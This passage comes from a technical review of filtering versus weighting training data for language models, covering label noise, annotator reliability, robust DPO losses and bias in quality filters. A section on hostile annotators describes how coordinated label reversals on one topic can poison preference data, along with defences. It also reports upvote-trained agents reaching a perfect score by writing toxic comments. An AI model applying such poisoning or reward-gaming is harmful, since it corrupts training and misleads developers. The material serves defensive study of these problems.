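| Filtering | −0.74 | 7.06 | 7.86 |
| One-step value estimate | 0.0 | 6.23 | 10.0 |
| ILQL | 0.0 | 9.83 | 10.0 |

The one-step method learns the average reward that followed each token in the data, while ILQL also looks for better continuations than the usual ones. The one-step method did worse than the filter with real votes, which depend on luck and timing, but got a perfect score with smoother predicted votes. Some of that improvement is suspect, because the model that predicted the votes also scored the test.

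*Critic Regularized Regression* gives an example in which luck misleads both filters and weights. One option gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, the other always gives 0.9, and two thirds of the data come from the first. The average reward is 0.63. A filter that keeps above-average rewards keeps the lucky half of the first option's data and all of the second's, so the model learns to choose each option half the time. Exponential weights favour the first option at every temperature, because its 1s are as common in the data as the 0.9s and each gets more weight. Estimating each option's average reward before filtering or weighting solves the problem. A developer with one rating per response has the same problem and should either collect several ratings per response or score responses with a model trained on many ratings.

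On Reddit, ILQL was tuned more than the filtering method. Snell and colleagues reported the best of six steering strengths for ILQL, while filtering had only one version. The agents trained for upvotes also learned to write toxic comments. Their toxicity score was −5.00 with no measurable variation, worse than the −3.51 from ordinary training. They got a perfect popularity score by writing comments that the toxicity filter flagged every time.

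### History: filters and weights on control tasks

*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) describes the cleanest historical test. The data were recordings of simulated robots, some skilful and some clumsy. A network called a critic estimated each recorded action's advantage, meaning how much better it was than what the current controller would do. The researchers trained controllers either on only the actions with a positive advantage, or on all actions, each weighted by exp(advantage/β) capped at 20. The recordings and network designs were the same, and only the weight function changed. A stricter filter kept an action only if it beat the best of several alternatives sampled from the controller, instead of their average.

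| Task | Exponential weights | Filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 664 | 860 | 858 |
| Two-legged walker, stand | 797 | 881 | 929 |
| Robot arm, insert a ball | 625 | 654 | 636 |
| Humanoid, run | 586 | 412 | 226 |
| Humanoid, run down a corridor | 918 | 484 | 245 |
| Rodent, jump gaps | 957 | 492 | 392 |

The filter scored higher on nine of the 16 tasks in the two main suites, usually by a modest amount, while exponential weights scored about twice as high or more on several of the hard tasks. On simple tasks, a few good actions are enough to learn from. The filter removes the bad ones completely, whereas a policy trained with exponential weights still copies them a little. A humanoid has dozens of joints to coordinate and needs far more examples. On the running task, the filter kept only 10–12% of the actions and the stricter filter kept 2–5%, and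 scores fell as less data was kept. The researchers suggest that this shortage of data likely explains the filter's lower scores, though they did not test this by giving it more data.

By analogy, a filter should work well when the fine-tuning goal is narrow, such as a house style for refusals, and should be riskier when one dataset has to cover a broad range of behaviour. The analogy is loose because a robot's critic, and therefore its filter, changes throughout training, whereas most language model developers score their data once.

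Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, studied data from control tasks in which poor actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. They first tried nine versions of exponential weighting, with different values of β and different ways of rescaling the advantages, on three standard tasks. The ranking of the versions changed from task to task. One version came first on a walking task with a score of 4,509 and last on a hopping task with 26. They judged the method too sensitive and used a filter in all their later experiments.

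That decision was about convenience, and the nine-way test doesn't show the filter scoring higher. The test also gives some support to weighting. The worst results came from versions that normalized the advantages or standardized the critic's output. The gentlest version, which only clipped the advantages, scored 4,138, 3,577 and 7,942 on the three tasks, against the best published results of 3,747, 3,621 and 7,750. A clipped weight with a moderate temperature was a safe choice on all three.

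Grigsby and Qi also found a fault in filters that work inside each batch. The critic typically gave more than half of the data a negative advantage, and sometimes 90%. If the filter rejects 90% of a batch of 512 examples, only about 51 determine the update, so the update is erratic. Drawing examples with a probability that rises with their advantage filled the batches with useful data. This raised the score from 502 to 828 on the noisiest version of a walking task. On a reaching task where half the data were expert and the other half nearly as good, it cut the score from 451 to 137, probably by making the model overfit. Filtering before training avoids the shortage of examples, because every batch is full of examples that passed.

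### Why the results conflict

How strongly a rule favors high-scoring data matters more than the rule's shape. The table shows how many standard deviations each rule adds to the average score of the training data, assuming normally distributed scores and the same effective sample size for all three rules. The rule in the last column discards everything below a cut-off and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it, as A-LoL does with positive advantages.

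| Effective sample size | Filter | exp(score/β) | Cut-off, then proportional weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.47 (β = 2.1) | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.83 (β = 1.2) | 0.94 |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.27 (β = 0.79) | 1.52 |

Exponential weights give a higher average score than the filter when selection is gentle and a lower one when it is severe. The combined rule scores higher than both, and no set of non-negative weights scores higher than the combined rule at the same effective sample size. But the rules differ by at most 0.25, while tightening selection from 80% to 20% adds between 0.8 and 1.05.

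By the same calculation, weighting at the temperature of 5 that Hu and colleagues chose raises the average score by 0.2, while a cut-off at the mean raises it by 0.8. They therefore compared a filter with weights that had a quarter of its effect on the average score. The imbalance was larger in Korbak and colleagues' experiment. Neither experiment shows how the two rules would compare if both raised the average score by the same amount.

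If the scorer's errors are random and normally distributed, they reduce every figure in the table by the same proportion, so the ranking of the rules stays the same. Occasional huge errors hurt exponential weights more than a filter, as in the five-response example. At a temperature of 1, an error of three standard deviations multiplies a response's weight by 20, so exponential weights need a tight cap or a scorer that doesn't make huge errors. Weighting can still work with a lot of bad data when the scores are good. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that reweighting a deliberately corrupted reasoning dataset came close to training on the original clean one.

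A strict filter does more harm when the dataset is small. Keeping 10% of a million examples leaves 100,000, which is plenty for most fine-tuning, but keeping 10% of 5,000 leaves only 500. Strict filtering can also skew the data. When Driss and colleagues kept only a small fraction of the Arena pairs, the selected preferences leaned towards longer responses, and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that the reward model had learned to use length as a shortcut.

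Model size has the least evidence of any factor. None of these experiments ran both rules on the same data at several sizes. Driss and colleagues learned weights with a model of 0.5 billion parameters and found that the same weights also improved models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion over ordinary training, but they compared weighting with filters only on the small model. The PrefCleanBench results are a reason for caution, because changing the base model turned a helpful filter into a harmful one on a small dataset.

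The results also depend on tuning effort. Snell and colleagues compared exponential advantage weights with filtering in a game where the model asks questions to identify an image and loses points for questions with yes-or-no answers. The best weighted model scored −5.96 and the best filtered model −7.48, but the standard deviation across settings was 2.82 for the weights and 0.72 for the filter. After such a test, a team that can try many settings would probably choose weighting, while a team that tries only one could easily conclude that filtering is better.

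### How to run a fair pilot

Since no published comparison settles the matter for a new dataset, a developer should run a small one, and keep everything equal except the rule:

1. Set aside test prompts and a second scorer that shares neither its training labels nor its base model with the first. Don't use either for tuning.
2. Remove duplicates, score every example once with the first scorer, and save the scores for all the rules to use.
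3. Choose two effective sample sizes, such as 80% and 40%. For the filter, keep that share of the examples. For the weights, adjust the temperature until the weights, after clipping, give the same figure.
4. Add a model trained on all the data with equal weights.
5. Give every version the same batch size, the same number of updates and the same number of attempts at finding a good learning rate. Choose the learning rate on separate validation data.
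6. Train each version with five random seeds, using the same five throughout.
7. Compare the models with the second scorer, and ask people to judge a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them.

The comparison takes 25 training runs after the learning-rate search (two rules at two strengths, plus the equal-weight model, with five seeds each). The pilot can use a small model because it only aims to rank the rules, but the developer should repeat the top two at full size. Repeating DRIVE's shuffling test on the winner takes five more runs. For a filter, shuffling means training on a random subset of the same size as the filtered one.

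When both versions train for the same number of updates, the filtered version makes more passes through its data. If the filter keeps 40% of the examples, the model sees each of them two and a half times, while the weighted version sees every example once. The developer can save the model at regular intervals to check whether the filtered version peaks early and then overfits. If it does, the developer should compare the best checkpoint from each version, chosen on the validation data.

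A test of advantage weights also needs a version that keeps only the examples with a positive advantage and weights them equally. Comparing it with the weighted version shows whether the weights help beyond filtering alone. The A-LoL experiments did not include this version.

The more seeds the pilot uses, the smaller the difference it can detect. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, two versions with three seeds each must differ by about 2.3 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. With five seeds each, they must differ by about 1.5 points. Many published gaps between rules are no bigger than that.

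A developer who wants to learn the weights must also decide how to use the trusted data. Driss and colleagues compared three options: training on all their trusted pairs, using all of them to learn the weights, and reserving 250 for the weights while training on the rest. The split gave the lowest test loss at every budget they tried. In a pilot, the filter should get the same trusted pairs, both for training and for choosing its cut-off. Otherwise the weighted version will have better information, which is the flaw in the published comparisons.

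## Protecting the model from careless and hostile annotators

A pilot of that kind measures average quality, but it can't show what would happen if a tenth of the annotators clicked at random, or if a few of them worked together to change how the model handles one topic. To predict that, a developer has to know roughly how many labels are wrong and whether the errors share a cause.

### How many labels are wrong

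*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected error rates from earlier papers and estimated that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. Crowd workers' labels differed from the reference labels on 19–37% of pairs in MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and reward models' labels differed on 21–37% of pairs across four datasets.

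These rates count any departure from the reference as an error, so they include close calls and honest disagreement. Stricter counts are far lower. Song and colleagues searched Anthropic-HH in 2026 and confirmed faults in about 2.4% of the pairs, though they checked only the pairs that their method had flagged. A developer can estimate the error rate in their own data by asking trusted people to relabel 300 random pairs. If 20% are wrong, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

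To test the effect of label noise, Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth, corrupted a chosen share of its labels, and trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on them with DPO. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the SFT model it started from. Ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The widely quoted loss of 30 points therefore applies only where the labels are already close to random. Training still improved on the SFT model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

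The experiments used three kinds of noise. The first flipped labels at random, the second made flips more likely when the two responses had similar rewards, and the third added random errors to the rewards before comparing them. At the same noise rate, all three did about the same damage. Filtering out the pairs with the closest rewards did nothing against random flips but helped against the other two kinds, even though a good setting removed more than half of the data.

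The filter missed random flips because it measured how far apart the two responses were without checking which one the label favoured, and random flips are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones. A filter that also checks which response the label favours, as the reward-model committee in PrefCleanBench does, can catch them. Gao and colleagues also took the confidences from the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so a real scorer would do worse on the other two kinds of noise.

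### Measuring each annotator's reliability

Filters that use only the text miss useful information about who gave the label. The most direct check is to hide pairs with trusted answers among those each annotator labels. An annotator who gets 40 out of 50 right has an estimated accuracy of 80%, give or take 11 percentage points.

A developer without trusted answers can test an annotator by showing her the same pair twice, days apart, with the responses in the opposite order the second time. If her accuracy is p and her errors are independent, her two answers will match p² + (1 − p)² of the time, which is 82% for an accuracy of 0.9 and 52% for 0.6. An annotator who always picks the response on the left will contradict herself every time. A high score on repeats doesn't prove that an annotator is accurate, though, because one who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent.

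Agreement between annotators gives another estimate. If annotators 1 and 2 have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make independent errors, the share of pairs on which they agree, a₁₂, satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. If all three do better than chance, their accuracies must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. For larger groups, developers can use the 1979 Dawid–Skene model. It estimates the true labels from the votes, estimates each annotator's accuracy from those labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

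### Weighting annotators or excluding them

Once the developer has each annotator's accuracy p, the best way to combine independent votes is to weight each annotator's vote by log(p / (1 − p)). An annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, one with an accuracy of 0.6 gets 0.41, and one who guesses at random, with an accuracy of 0.5, gets 0.

Suppose one annotator has an accuracy of 0.9 and six others have 0.6. If all six disagree with the first, their combined weight is 2.43, so they outvote her. A cut-off at 0.65 would leave only her label. The weighted vote is the better bet here, but only just, because the six are right 56% of the time in such cases. They are also rarely unanimous against her, so weighting barely improves the labels overall:

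| Behaviour of the six | Label accuracy, weighted vote | Label accuracy, cut-off at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 90.1% | 90% |
| Always vote together | 60% | 90% |

If the six collude, their votes carry only as much information as one vote, but the formula still gives them a combined weight of 2.43, so they win every disagreement. In this example, excluding them loses a tenth of a point when they are honest and gains 30 points when they aren't. With 20 honest annotators at 0.6 instead of six, the cut-off would throw away much more.

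The cut-off protects the labels only if the developer measures each annotator's accuracy against trusted answers. If the developer instead estimates accuracy from how often annotators agree, the six colluders appear perfect because they always agree with one another. The good annotator agrees with them on 58% of pairs, so her estimated accuracy is 0.58 and the cut-off removes her.

The developer can detect colluding annotators by checking how often they make the same mistakes on trusted pairs. Two people with independent errors and an accuracy of 0.6 should both be wrong on about 16 pairs in 100, while two colluders with that accuracy will both be wrong on about 40. The developer can then count the whole group as one annotator, with a weight of 0.41. Colluders who behave well except on one topic will pass this test unless some trusted pairs cover that topic.

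### Estimating reliability during training

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which leaves no votes to combine. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the model being trained as the second opinion. For DPO, their estimate of the probability that a label is correct simplifies to

confidence = σ( gap + log(r / (1 − r)) )

where r is the annotator's estimated reliability and the gap, as before, is positive when the model ranks the two responses as the label does. The second term is the voting weight from above. If the gap is −3, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.31, and one from an annotator with 0.6 gets 0.07.

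The training loss is a weighted average of the usual DPO loss and the loss for the opposite label, with the confidence as the weight on the first and one minus the confidence as the weight on the second. After each batch, the method moves each annotator's reliability towards the average confidence of her labels in that batch.

With DPO and confidences recomputed before every step, as in their practical version, Cao and colleagues' method weakens suspect labels but doesn't reverse them while r is above 0.5. The net push towards the recorded label is the confidence minus σ(gap), which is always positive under these conditions. This differs from the paper's description, in which a low confidence turns training towards the opposite preference. Not reversing labels may be an advantage, since label flipping did badly in PrefCleanBench.

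One label with a confidence of 0.037 came from a prompt that asked for a single number classifying a text. The preferred response gave the right number but followed it with a long series of made-up problems and solutions. The rejected response gave the same number and one line of explanation.

The method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Those datasets don't identify annotators, so the runs assumed a single annotator with an initial reliability of 0.9. With an initial reliability of 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, Mistral-7B's win rate was only between 30.9% and 31.4%, so more than half of its gain depended on starting at 0.9.

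On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, the win rate rose over plain DPO by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. This comparison doesn't show whether a separate reliability for each annotator works better than one shared value. The method also lowers the reliability of anyone who often disagrees with the model, including people with minority views. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

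### Finding careless users

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from users, who can't easily be tested with trusted pairs because they write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two responses with models of different strength. If the stronger model wins a share μ of fair comparisons, a user with attentiveness η should choose it with probability

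0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5)

With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from these choices and keeps all the labels of the users who rank highest.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, using a reward model for the attentive choices and coin flips for the careless ones. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the DPO-trained model's win rate against the model it started from in all four main tests, by between 1 and 6 points. In two of the tests, the cut-off matched the share of careless users, which was exactly 20%. When more users were careless, a stricter cut-off worked better.

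When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference (59% with and without it), although filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have reached 67%. The main tests also assumed that μ was the same for everyone. A careful user whose questions suit the weaker model would look careless, and a hostile user could pass the filter by answering honestly most of the time.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

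A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still change the loss to allow for some of them. Let L be the DPO loss for the recorded label, L′ the loss for the opposite label, and ε the assumed share of wrong labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) uses

(1 − ε) × L + ε × L′

With ε = 0.2, the loss is 0.8L + 0.2L′, where L is the loss on the recorded preference and L′ is the loss with that preference reversed. This loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 80%, which prevents overconfidence but also limits the model's confidence in correct labels.

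Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the opposite loss instead:

[(1 − ε) × L − ε × L′] / (1 − 2ε)

At 20% noise, the coefficients are 1.33 for the loss on the recorded label and −0.33 for the loss on the opposite label. They cancel the effect of random flips on average. Each pair's label is right 80% of the time, so the average coefficient is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 for the true preference's loss and 0 for the opposite loss.

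This guarantee holds for the average over many labels. With a single label per pair, the loss has no lower bound and keeps falling as the model grows more confident in that label, whether or not the label is correct. The unbounded negative weights in offline reinforcement learning cause the same problem. The developer also has to supply ε.

Dr.DPO, a distributionally robust version of DPO, does not require a known noise rate. It weights each pair in a batch by exp(−L/β′), where L is the pair's loss and β′ is a temperature, so a pair counts for less when the model's ranking conflicts with its label. At β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to σ(gap), the fixed map that Qu and colleagues compared with learned weights.

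*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines down-weighting with filtering. It adds α × σ(−gap) to the DPO loss and rescales the total, with α = 14 in the main runs. The added term levels off when the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label, so the pair loses most of its influence on training. Between rounds of training, the method drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then generates new responses to the dropped prompts, pairs them with the original responses, which it labels as worse, and adds the lowest-loss pair for each prompt to the training data.

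The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the recorded label, calculated from the formulas. If the model is right about all three pairs, the label with a gap of 3 is correct and the one with a gap of −3 is wrong.

| Loss | Gap 3 | Gap 0 | Gap −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
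| Dr.DPO, β′ = 1 (before normalizing) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| RE-PO, reliability 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

With DPO, the wrong label produces a gradient 20 times as large as the correct one does. The ratio is about 6 for RE-PO, 3.4 for rDPO, 2.3 for ROPO and 1 for Dr.DPO. The lower ratios also apply to correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet, because a rule based only on the reward gap between the two responses treats hard examples and mislabeled ones the same way.

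Liang and colleagues tested four of these losses with random flips. The results for Mistral-7B are win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | UltraFeedback, none flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | TL;DR, none flipped | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 49.6 |
| cDPO | 76.3 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 49.4 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 75.8 |

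Across two models and three datasets, rDPO did worse than DPO in all six comparisons when no noise was added and better in all six when 40% of labels were flipped. In their main runs, which also had no added noise, Cao and colleagues found rDPO slightly worse than DPO on Mistral and clearly worse on Llama. rDPO seems worth using only when a developer has good evidence of heavy, random noise.

ROPO had a 16-point lead on TL;DR even when no labels were deliberately flipped. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors already in the data, but ROPO also trains on new responses that the other methods never see. They describe the filter as the most effective part of the method, but on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss added 3.7 points, the filter added another 1.7, and the new responses subtracted 0.4. A later version of the paper reports that ROPO also beat its rivals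 under four more realistic kinds of noise.

In ROPO, Liang and colleagues let each pair's weight vary between 0 and 1, fixed the total, and proved that the weights that minimize the training loss are all 0 or 1, so the best soft weighting is a filter. This is because the objective is just a weighted sum of the pairs' losses, and moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss one always lowers it. PORT shows that adding a penalty for uneven weights changes this result.

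### Weighting tokens instead of pairs

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, start from the observation that a response is rarely all good or all bad. A rejected answer may contain sound reasoning, and a preferred one may contain a false claim. They look for token weights that limit how far noisy labels push the gradient off course, with a KL penalty for moving the weighted data away from the original data. The solution is proportional to

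exp(−λ × chance that the label is wrong × size of the token's gradient)

As λ grows, the penalty matters less and the weights approach a hard filter. Filtering and exponential weighting therefore solve the same problem with different penalties on uneven weights.

Nobody knows the chance that a given label is wrong, and computing a gradient for each token is expensive, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability that the model gives them. At each position, it subtracts the preferred response's rank from the rejected response's rank, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the weight to

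1.5 × exp(−0.3 × difference)

If the rejected token has a much higher rank than the preferred one, the label is suspect and gets a lower weight. The substitute is rough, with a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity in the theory. It also compares the tenth word of one response with the tenth word of the other even if they are unrelated.

Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset, and trained two models with three seeds each. The table gives win rates judged by GPT.

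| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8 | 46.3 |
| cDPO | 60.5 | 46.9 |
| rDPO | 62.1 | 50.4 |
| Dr.DPO | 61.6 | 52.5 |
| fDPO (filter) | 60.7 | 48.7 |
| SamS (filter) | 64.8 | 53.8 |
| PORT | 67.6 | 53.6 |

PORT came first on the older model and tied with a filter on the newer one. On both models, SamS, which chooses training examples as the model learns, beat all three robust losses in the table.

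The PORT weights can only range from 1.11 to 2.02, so the most trusted token counts less than twice as much as the least trusted. The weights also aren't normalized. Giving every token a weight of 1.5 would be the same as raising DPO's constant c by half, so a developer should test uniform weights as a baseline before attributing any improvement to the token-level weighting.

The theory suggests weighting the data only after some training. When labels are flipped at random, Zhu and colleagues can guarantee that weighting helps only once the noise rate exceeds the average probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 50% at the start of training, so weighting may do harm until the model has learned to separate most of the correctly labeled pairs.

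### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of these tests flip labels at random, but real annotators often share a bias. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with two kinds of label flips. One was random, and the other depended on response length and taught the model to prefer shorter responses. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly. GAPO is their method.

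| Share flipped | Random: DPO | Random: Dr.DPO | Random: GAPO | Length: DPO | Length: Dr.DPO | Length: GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Dr.DPO beat DPO at every level of random noise. With length-dependent flips, it was 10 points ahead at 10% noise but 5 to 7 points behind from 20% upwards. DPO's score rose as noise increased from 10% to 20%, which suggests that results vary by a few points from run to run, but Dr.DPO trailed at three noise levels in a row.

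The likely reason is that, as with learned weights, a model that has picked up a consistent bias gives the biased labels more weight, and the honest labels then start to look like errors. RE-PO and ROPO also use the model's own ranking to assess labels, so they should be vulnerable to the same feedback loop. The result also limits the finding by Gao and colleagues that the type of noise hardly matters. None of their three types favoured one kind of response, whereas here flipping 10% of labels lowered DPO's score by 1 point when the flips were random and by nearly 12 when they depended on length.

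GAPO nudges the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin between preferred and rejected responses in a batch, then gives less weight to pairs whose margin falls sharply. It was more robust than Dr.DPO, but only matched DPO at 40% length-dependent label flips.

GAPO doesn't remove much of the noise. When 20% of the pairs were flipped at random, the flipped pairs ended the first epoch with weights 16.9% smaller than those of clean pairs, so they still held about 17% of the total weight.

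### Hostile labels

A hostile annotator can do serious damage while barely changing the overall noise rate. Suppose 200 of a dataset's 100,000 pairs are about one medicine. Reversing 120 of those labels raises the overall noise rate by only 0.12 percentage points, but makes most of the labels about the medicine wrong. At a noise rate of 0.12%, rDPO's coefficients would be 1.001 and −0.001, which makes it almost identical to ordinary DPO. A reward model trained on the same labels would learn the reversed preference and score the reversed labels as correct.

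*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a defence that limits the damage from false labels without trying to identify them. The developer assumes that an attacker has reversed at most K labels. In a simplified model where the log-probability of a response depends linearly on fixed features, reversing a label shifts that pair's gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the developer can calculate the possible damage from every pair before training. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest possible damage, and Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight.

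The guarantee limits two shifts in the average gradient. Let S be the sum of the K largest damage scores, δ the largest score among the remaining pairs, and N the number of pairs. Removing good data shifts the gradient by at most (Kδ + S)/N, and the surviving false labels shift it by at most Kδ/(N − K). Without any defence, the false labels could shift it by at most S/N, which is less than the first limit alone. The guarantee therefore doesn't prove that trimming helps, and Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank methods. Removing good data may shift the gradient by far less than the limit. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the false labels fell on high-damage pairs, and the softer version kept more of the good data.

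In practice, trimming could also remove the examples that teach the model to be safe. The scores are highest where the two responses differ most, and a pair that contrasts a refusal with a dangerous answer may be one of these. Developers should read the K pairs before deleting them and, where possible, have trusted people relabel them instead.

A simpler defence is to restrict what each annotator can label. If no annotator may label more than 2% of the pairs on any topic, reversing 60% of a topic's labels takes at least 30 accounts. Assigning pairs at random also stops annotators from choosing the topics they care about.

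### A stress test

A developer can measure how well a rule resists bad labels by adding some on purpose:

1. Choose 10% of the pairs, ideally from those whose labels trusted people have checked.
2. Make three corrupted copies of the dataset. In the first, reverse labels at random. In the second, reverse them only for one group, such as pairs in one language or pairs in which the longer response won. In the third, pick some annotators and one topic, and reverse all their labels on that topic.
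3. Rerun the whole process on each copy, including training the scorer and estimating each annotator's reliability. A scorer trained before the errors went in would make every rule look better than it is.
4. Record the share of the total weight that the added errors keep under each rule. If the weights change during training, save them after every epoch.
5. Record how much weight the correct labels lose within the same group or topic.
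6. Train a model on each copy, and test it separately on the affected prompts.

If the data consists of rated responses instead of pairs, the developer should raise the scores of some bad responses. To test advantage weighting, the developer should also lower the scores of other responses to the same prompts, because that can also promote a bad response.

Published results for random errors give a rough standard. When 20% of labels were flipped, the flipped pairs kept 10–15% of the weight with Qu and colleagues' learned weighting and about 17% with GAPO.

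The next table shows what to expect when 10% of labels are wrong, assuming the scorer gives every correctly labeled pair a gap of 1.5 and each mislabeled pair a gap that depends on the kind of error.

| Added errors | Scorer's gap for them | Weight kept, cut-off at 0 | Weight kept, σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, and the scorer spots them | −1.5 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Coordinated, on a topic the scorer barely knows | 0.2 | 10% | 7.0% |
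| Group-specific, and the scorer has learned the habit | 1.5 | 10% | 10% |

The cut-off works better against errors that the scorer detects, and weighting works better when the scores are uncertain. Neither helps once the scorer has learned the error. If a developer's results resemble the third row, changing the rule or its temperature won't fix the problem. The developer needs new labels for that group from people outside the original workforce.

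## Checking whose values the model absorbs

A scorer can also be consistently unfair to a group of people. If it gives low scores to the way they write, or to opinions they tend to hold, every rule that relies on those scores will move the model away from that writing or those opinions. The developer may think the rule is only removing noise.

### How a quality score becomes a value choice

The best evidence comes from pretraining, where developers have filtered web text for years. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from reference texts, which were Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. The classifier gave a page a higher quality score the more it resembled the reference texts.

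In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from its published description and scored 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. They compared average scores for 968 of the schools with census and education data. Scores were higher for articles from larger schools, from urban areas, and from places with more graduates and more expensive homes.

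Each effect was small. The average score rose by one percentage point for every 14-point increase in the county's urban population, 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or doubling of home values. By these estimates, a school in a wholly urban county where 60% of local adults have degrees would score about 11 points above one in a wholly rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so the classifier's scores depend mostly on other things, such as topic. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

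Wealthier schools may simply produce better articles, and Gururangan and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't ask anyone to rate the articles. They did test the classifier against other standards of quality, and its scores matched them poorly. It gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets. Its scores for English-language exam essays were much more closely related to the essay question than to the examiner's mark. It also rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below amateur fan fiction.

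*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on 10.3 million websites with a page describing their owners. When set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, a copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of the pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. When set to keep only the top 10%, it kept 38% of the pages by news correspondents. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed languages, and some were in English but full of local names.

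The researchers did not find every bias they looked for. The filters generally favored individuals' pages over those of organizations, and a country's scores had no significant link to its GDP. A site's topic usually affected the quality classifiers' scores more than its owner's location did. A filter can still disadvantage a group that writes mostly about topics the reference texts rarely cover.

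Softer selection doesn't remove the bias. Lucy and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a strict cut-off. On average, a page with a 10% chance of selection counts a tenth as much as a page certain to be selected, just as it would with an instance weight of 0.1.

Reward models have similar problems. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that the opinions these models favour on controversial topics matched those of several demographic groups poorly, and that the models could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to favour a particular group's preferences was not enough to correct this. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), which concerns bias against African American Language, points out that developers disclose little about who annotated most reward datasets. This makes it hard to tell whose preferences a score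 represents.

### What a majority vote removes

Minority views can also disappear before any scoring, when a developer merges several annotators' votes into one label by majority. Suppose 30% of annotators hold a minority view on a question, and the developer assigns annotators at random. The minority view becomes the label 22% of the time with three votes per example, 16% with five, and 8% with eleven. Adding votes makes labels more accurate when a question has a right answer that most annotators can find, but on a question of values it further shrinks the minority view's share of the labels. Keeping every vote as a separate label would leave that share at 30%.

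Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They call majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination because, on subjective tasks such as judging toxicity, the largest group's judgments replace everyone else's. They describe one system in which a developer chooses the make-up of a simulated jury. Changing the jury's make-up altered 14% of toxicity decisions. They also criticize treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose differences should be removed.

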